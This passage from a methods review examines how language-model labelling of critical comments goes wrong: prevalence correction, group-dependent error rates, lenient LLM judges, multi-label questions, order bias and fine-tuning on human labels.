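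The interval also does not account for disagreement about what counts as criticism. In *AraCrypto-ML*, Bessghaier, Rouine and colleagues (2026) used a model to label 10,000 Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency and corrected the totals with 1,000 hand-labelled posts. One label, "Skeptical-Warning", covered posts that alert readers to fraud, crashes and other dangers. The correction lowered its share only from 31.1% to 30.2%, with an interval of 28.1% to 32.2%.

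For those figures, a third annotator had settled the labels on which the first two disagreed. The corrected share was 25.1% with only the first annotator's labels as the reference and 28.2% with only the second's, a larger difference than the correction made.

### Error rates that differ between groups

The correction can make a comparison worse if the model treats two groups differently. Suppose 40% of comments are critical in both a blunt forum and a polite one, and the model's false benign rate is 0.30 in the first and 0.60 in the second. The false alarm rate is 0.05 in both. An analyst who mixes equal numbers of hand-labelled comments from the two forums will estimate a single false benign rate of 0.45:

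| Forum | True share | Reported share | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 40% | 31% | 52% |
| Polite | 40% | 19% | 28% |

The corrected average is right, but the false gap has doubled from 12 points to 24. The analyst would need a separate hand-labelled sample from each forum.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) likewise argues that, in statistical analysis generally, even a model with 95% accuracy can badly distort a finding if its errors are related to the variables under study. For example, party names affect immigration labels, so a researcher comparing parties could mistake the effect of a name for a difference in policy.

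Researchers do not always test whether error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates on pairs of peer reviews that included AI-written ones, then applied them to pairs written only by people. It describes the assumption that the rates are the same for both as plausible but untested.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compares model labels with those of annotators from different demographic groups. On two datasets, the disagreement rate did not differ significantly between groups. On a third, it was 0.38 for Black annotators and 0.23 to 0.30 for other ethnic groups. The groups consist of people who labelled the texts, so the result doesn't show whether models misread some writers more than others.

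More elaborate methods use a random hand-labelled sample to correct an estimated relationship directly, without assuming constant error rates. Baumann and colleagues tested two. Both greatly reduced the rate of false findings, and one brought it down to the intended 5%. But they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that used model labels.

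### *Beyond Consensus* and lenient judges

Researchers who use models to grade other models' work have a similar problem, because a lenient judge approves bad answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this leniency on feedback about 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on the programs, then judged every model's feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts judged the feedback from six of the models, counting an item as invalid if it was incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

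Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid items but under 25% of the invalid ones. With "invalid" as the critical label, their false benign rates were above 0.75 and their false alarm rates below 0.04, which is a strong leniency bias. High accuracy again hid this bias because only about 7.5% of items were invalid. A judge that recognised exactly 96% of valid items and 25% of invalid ones would be right 91% of the time.

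Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid items, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. Its sensitivity, calculated with the signal detection formulas, was 1.07, compared with 1.08 for the judge that accepted 96% of valid items and caught 25% of invalid ones. Gemini rejected feedback more often than that judge but was no better at distinguishing valid feedback from invalid.

#### Voting and the minority veto

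Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. These are the largest errors that each method made:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of the 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
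| Regression with five hand-labelled models | 1.2 |

Before the repairs, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unusable, often because a judge had misquoted the feedback or its line number. The repairs reduced this to 3.5%.

The minority veto marks an item as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. It accepted 95.5% of the valid items and caught 30.9% of the invalid ones, compared with 19.2% caught by majority voting. The researchers used human labels to choose the threshold of four. In their separate test on held-out models, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points.

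The veto's totals are accurate mainly because its errors offset each other, as Zephyr's did on hate speech. At these error rates, it would reject 6.5% of items when 7.5% are invalid, but only 15% if 40% were invalid. Even in the original data, only about a third of the items it rejected would be invalid.

No voting rule could have caught all the invalid items. The paper gives two figures, 26% and 29%, for the share that every judge missed.

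#### Regression

The regression applies the prevalence equation to every pairing of a model that writes feedback with a model that judges it:

share approved = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

Here g is the true share of the writer's feedback that is valid, v⁺ is the share of valid items that the judge accepts, and v⁻ is the share of invalid items that it rejects. The 14 writers and 14 judges provide 196 approval rates, from which the method estimates 42 unknowns, one for each writer and two for each judge.

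Many combinations of values can fit these approval rates almost equally well, and without human labels the method tended to overestimate the judges' reliability. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from values known from human labels, with the greatest weight on v⁻.

The regression was about as accurate as the veto with hand labels for one model. With hand labels for five, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points across the six choices of which model to leave out. This is a small test, and labelling the feedback from five models took about 200 hours. The regression also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer. Like the simpler correction, it fixes the total but does not identify the invalid items.

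These results come from old models, and they don't show that models read hostile comments too positively. Judging feedback on a program requires understanding the code, so a judge may approve bad feedback because it has misunderstood the bug.

### Separate questions for criticism, advice and hostility

Correcting totals can't help an analyst who needs the right label on each comment. A model that must choose between "critical" and "constructive suggestion" will lose information whenever a comment is both. Asking separate yes-or-no questions avoids the forced choice:

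| Comment | Finds fault or expresses doubt? | Proposes a change? | Attacks someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Run the buses later in the evening" | No | Yes | No |
| "The bus lanes will ruin the high street, so put them on the ring road" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Whoever drew up this plan is an idiot" | Yes | No | Yes |

The analyst could add a question about whether the commenter accepts the plan's aim, as anyone making a constructive suggestion does by definition. With these answers, they could count every critical comment, including those that also offer advice.

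Bessghaier and colleagues used this format in their cryptocurrency study, asking the model five independent questions about each post. Of the 3,108 posts it labelled as warnings, 1,471 were also market commentary, so a single-choice format could have hidden almost half of the warnings. On the hand-labelled posts, the model found 88% of the warnings, and 84% of its warning labels were correct. But the study did not include a single-choice version for comparison, so it is unclear how much the format helped.

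Asking about each label separately can also produce too many labels. The model gave two or more labels to 39.8% of the hand-labelled posts, while 29.6% had two or more reference labels. GPT-4 also found far too many content threats when Green and colleagues asked about each tactic separately. An analyst who uses this format should measure the false-positive and false-negative rates for each question.

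Missing categories cause a different problem. The judge model in Zhang and colleagues' ordering system could score only whether the assistant understood the customer, used the right brand voice and personalised its replies. Its written notes described 114 faults involving order confirmations or basket contents, and in 113 of these cases it marked the conversation down for "brand voice". The model had identified the faults but had no suitable category for them. A codebook that offered only "praise", "question" and "suggestion" could hide objections in the same way.

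### A separate label for challenges

A 2026 study of Community Notes shows how much criticism the word "suggestion" can cover. Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which users write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. Since February 2026, X's model Grok has drafted some of the notes, and contributors can submit "suggestions" for improving them. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, had GPT-5.5 sort these suggestions by intent:

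| Intent | Share of 10,458 suggestions |
|---|---|
| Challenges a claim | 40.1% |
| Comments on policy or says that no note is needed | 21.4% |
| Adds or requests context | 15.7% |
| Criticises a source | 7.3% |
| Makes a value judgement | 6.7% |
| Objects to AI-written notes | 4.8% |
| Proposes an edit to the wording | 4.1% |

An analyst who relied on X's term would count all of these as suggestions, although the largest group disputes what the note says. One contributor wrote, "Male loneliness epidemic is empirical fact."

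De and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rate separately how much usable guidance each suggestion gave, so a comment could count as challenging a claim whether or not it proposed a specific change. On 100 test suggestions, GPT-5.5's agreement with the two human coders on intent (Cohen's kappa) was 0.78 and 0.85, close to the coders' agreement with each other (0.88). On usable guidance, its agreement with them was only 0.64 and 0.61, while their agreement with each other was 0.95.

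The model was therefore good at recognising challenges but worse at judging whether a comment contained usable advice. De and colleagues did not report which way it erred. The study shows that the distinction is workable, but it doesn't show that the distinction reduces misreading, because they did not try a scheme without the challenge label. The scheme also doesn't isolate hostility, since "value judgement" covers insults, moral opinions and irrelevant remarks.

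### Definitions and contrasting examples

A codebook could use pairs of similar comments to explain the difference between criticism and advice. Someone who asks "Could the council check the results before adding more bus lanes?" is giving advice, because they accept the scheme and propose a check, while someone who asks "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?" is criticising the scheme without proposing anything. Because the two comments share a topic and similar words, the pair should make a model less likely to treat "check" as a sign of advice. Nobody appears to have tested such pairs on this distinction.

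Human coders can apply a definition of this kind consistently. In *SPOT*, Berriche, Nouri and colleagues (2025) labelled 43,305 French Facebook comments on articles that users had reported as false. They looked for comments that challenge or interrupt the discussion of a story, whatever their tone. "Is this true?" counts, and so does an ironic "When pigs fly". But "This is completely absurd!" doesn't count if the writer believes the story and is angry about the events it describes.

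The guidelines included rules and examples for irony and other difficult cases, and coders had to read the post and the surrounding comments. On a test of 500 comments, three coders reached an alpha of 0.80. That is high for a category that includes sceptical questions, although the study did not compare coders with and without the examples.

The evidence for models is less encouraging. Kotte's audit had mixed results from changing the prompt wording. Baumann and colleagues found that examples and detailed instructions together accounted for only 0.11% of the variation in wrong conclusions that their analysis could explain. The analysis probably understates the benefit of better prompts, because they may work by raising labelling accuracy, which it counted as a separate factor.

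Adding examples to the prompt seems to help language models detect sarcasm. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of eleven models in which examples improved detection, but smaller models trained on human labels still did better.

### Rating comments side by side

A model could judge which of two comments is more critical, instead of labelling each one separately. If it read every comment as too positive by the same amount, the bias would cancel out and the order would still be right. But a model that favoured polite wording would still rank polite criticism as less critical than it is.

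Side-by-side judgements can depend on the order in which the texts appear. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers, then reversed the order of the answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and the weakest changed 32.0%. An analyst should therefore present every pair in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

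A ranking also doesn't show how many comments are critical. To get a count, the analyst could compare each comment with a few that human coders consider barely critical. For 1,000 comments, this would take far fewer comparisons than comparing all 499,500 possible pairs. The method is untested for separating criticism from suggestions.

### Combining several models

Majority voting works best when models make different mistakes. If three models each missed 30% of critical comments independently, a majority vote would miss about 22%. If they all missed the same comments, the vote would still miss 30%.

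The mistakes in language models' verdicts overlap. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same model and found correlations between errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models, where 1 means the verdicts are always wrong together. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

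A majority vote among models can make a biased count look more trustworthy. Two of Kotte's three models greatly overcounted hate speech, so a majority vote would probably have overcounted it too. Counting a comment as critical if any model flags it reduces misses but adds false alarms. If three models each had a false alarm rate of 0.05 and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be about 0.14.

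Disagreement between models could still help an analyst decide which comments people should read, as Jain and colleagues propose for future work. The cryptocurrency study provides some support for this. Its model's labels exactly matched the reference on 85.2% of posts that the first two annotators agreed about, but on only 43.9% of those that a third annotator had to settle. The analyst would also need to check some comments on which the models agree, because the models may all have misread the same objection.

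### Training on human labels

An analyst with enough hand-labelled comments can fine-tune a model on them. Berriche and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a small French model, on their Facebook comments. Its F-score for finding critical interventions was 0.75, more than 10 points higher than that of any larger model they tested with prompts alone. Adding information about the post, the article and the surrounding comments raised the score to 0.78.

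This is the most relevant test of fine-tuning, because the comments included doubt and irony without openly negative words. But one researcher labelled the whole collection, so CamemBERT could learn that person's habits from the training comments and gain an advantage on the test comments over the prompted models, which could not learn them. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of labelling work, since only 9.9% of the comments were labelled critical.

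Fine-tuning can change the kind of errors a model makes as well as their number. Bazaid and Zubiaga's small fine-tuned models missed more sexist comments than GPT-5.6 Terra did. In Imamovic and colleagues' study, fine-tuning made Qwen produce more false positives.

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police incident logs, a fine-tuned model flagged too many statements as signs of vulnerability. Adjusting its totals with human reviews lowered the estimates for all four types of vulnerability, though the uncertainty intervals were wide for the rarer types. An analyst who fine-tunes a model on resident comments should therefore keep some hand-labelled comments out of the training data to measure the fine-tuned model's error rates and correct its totals.
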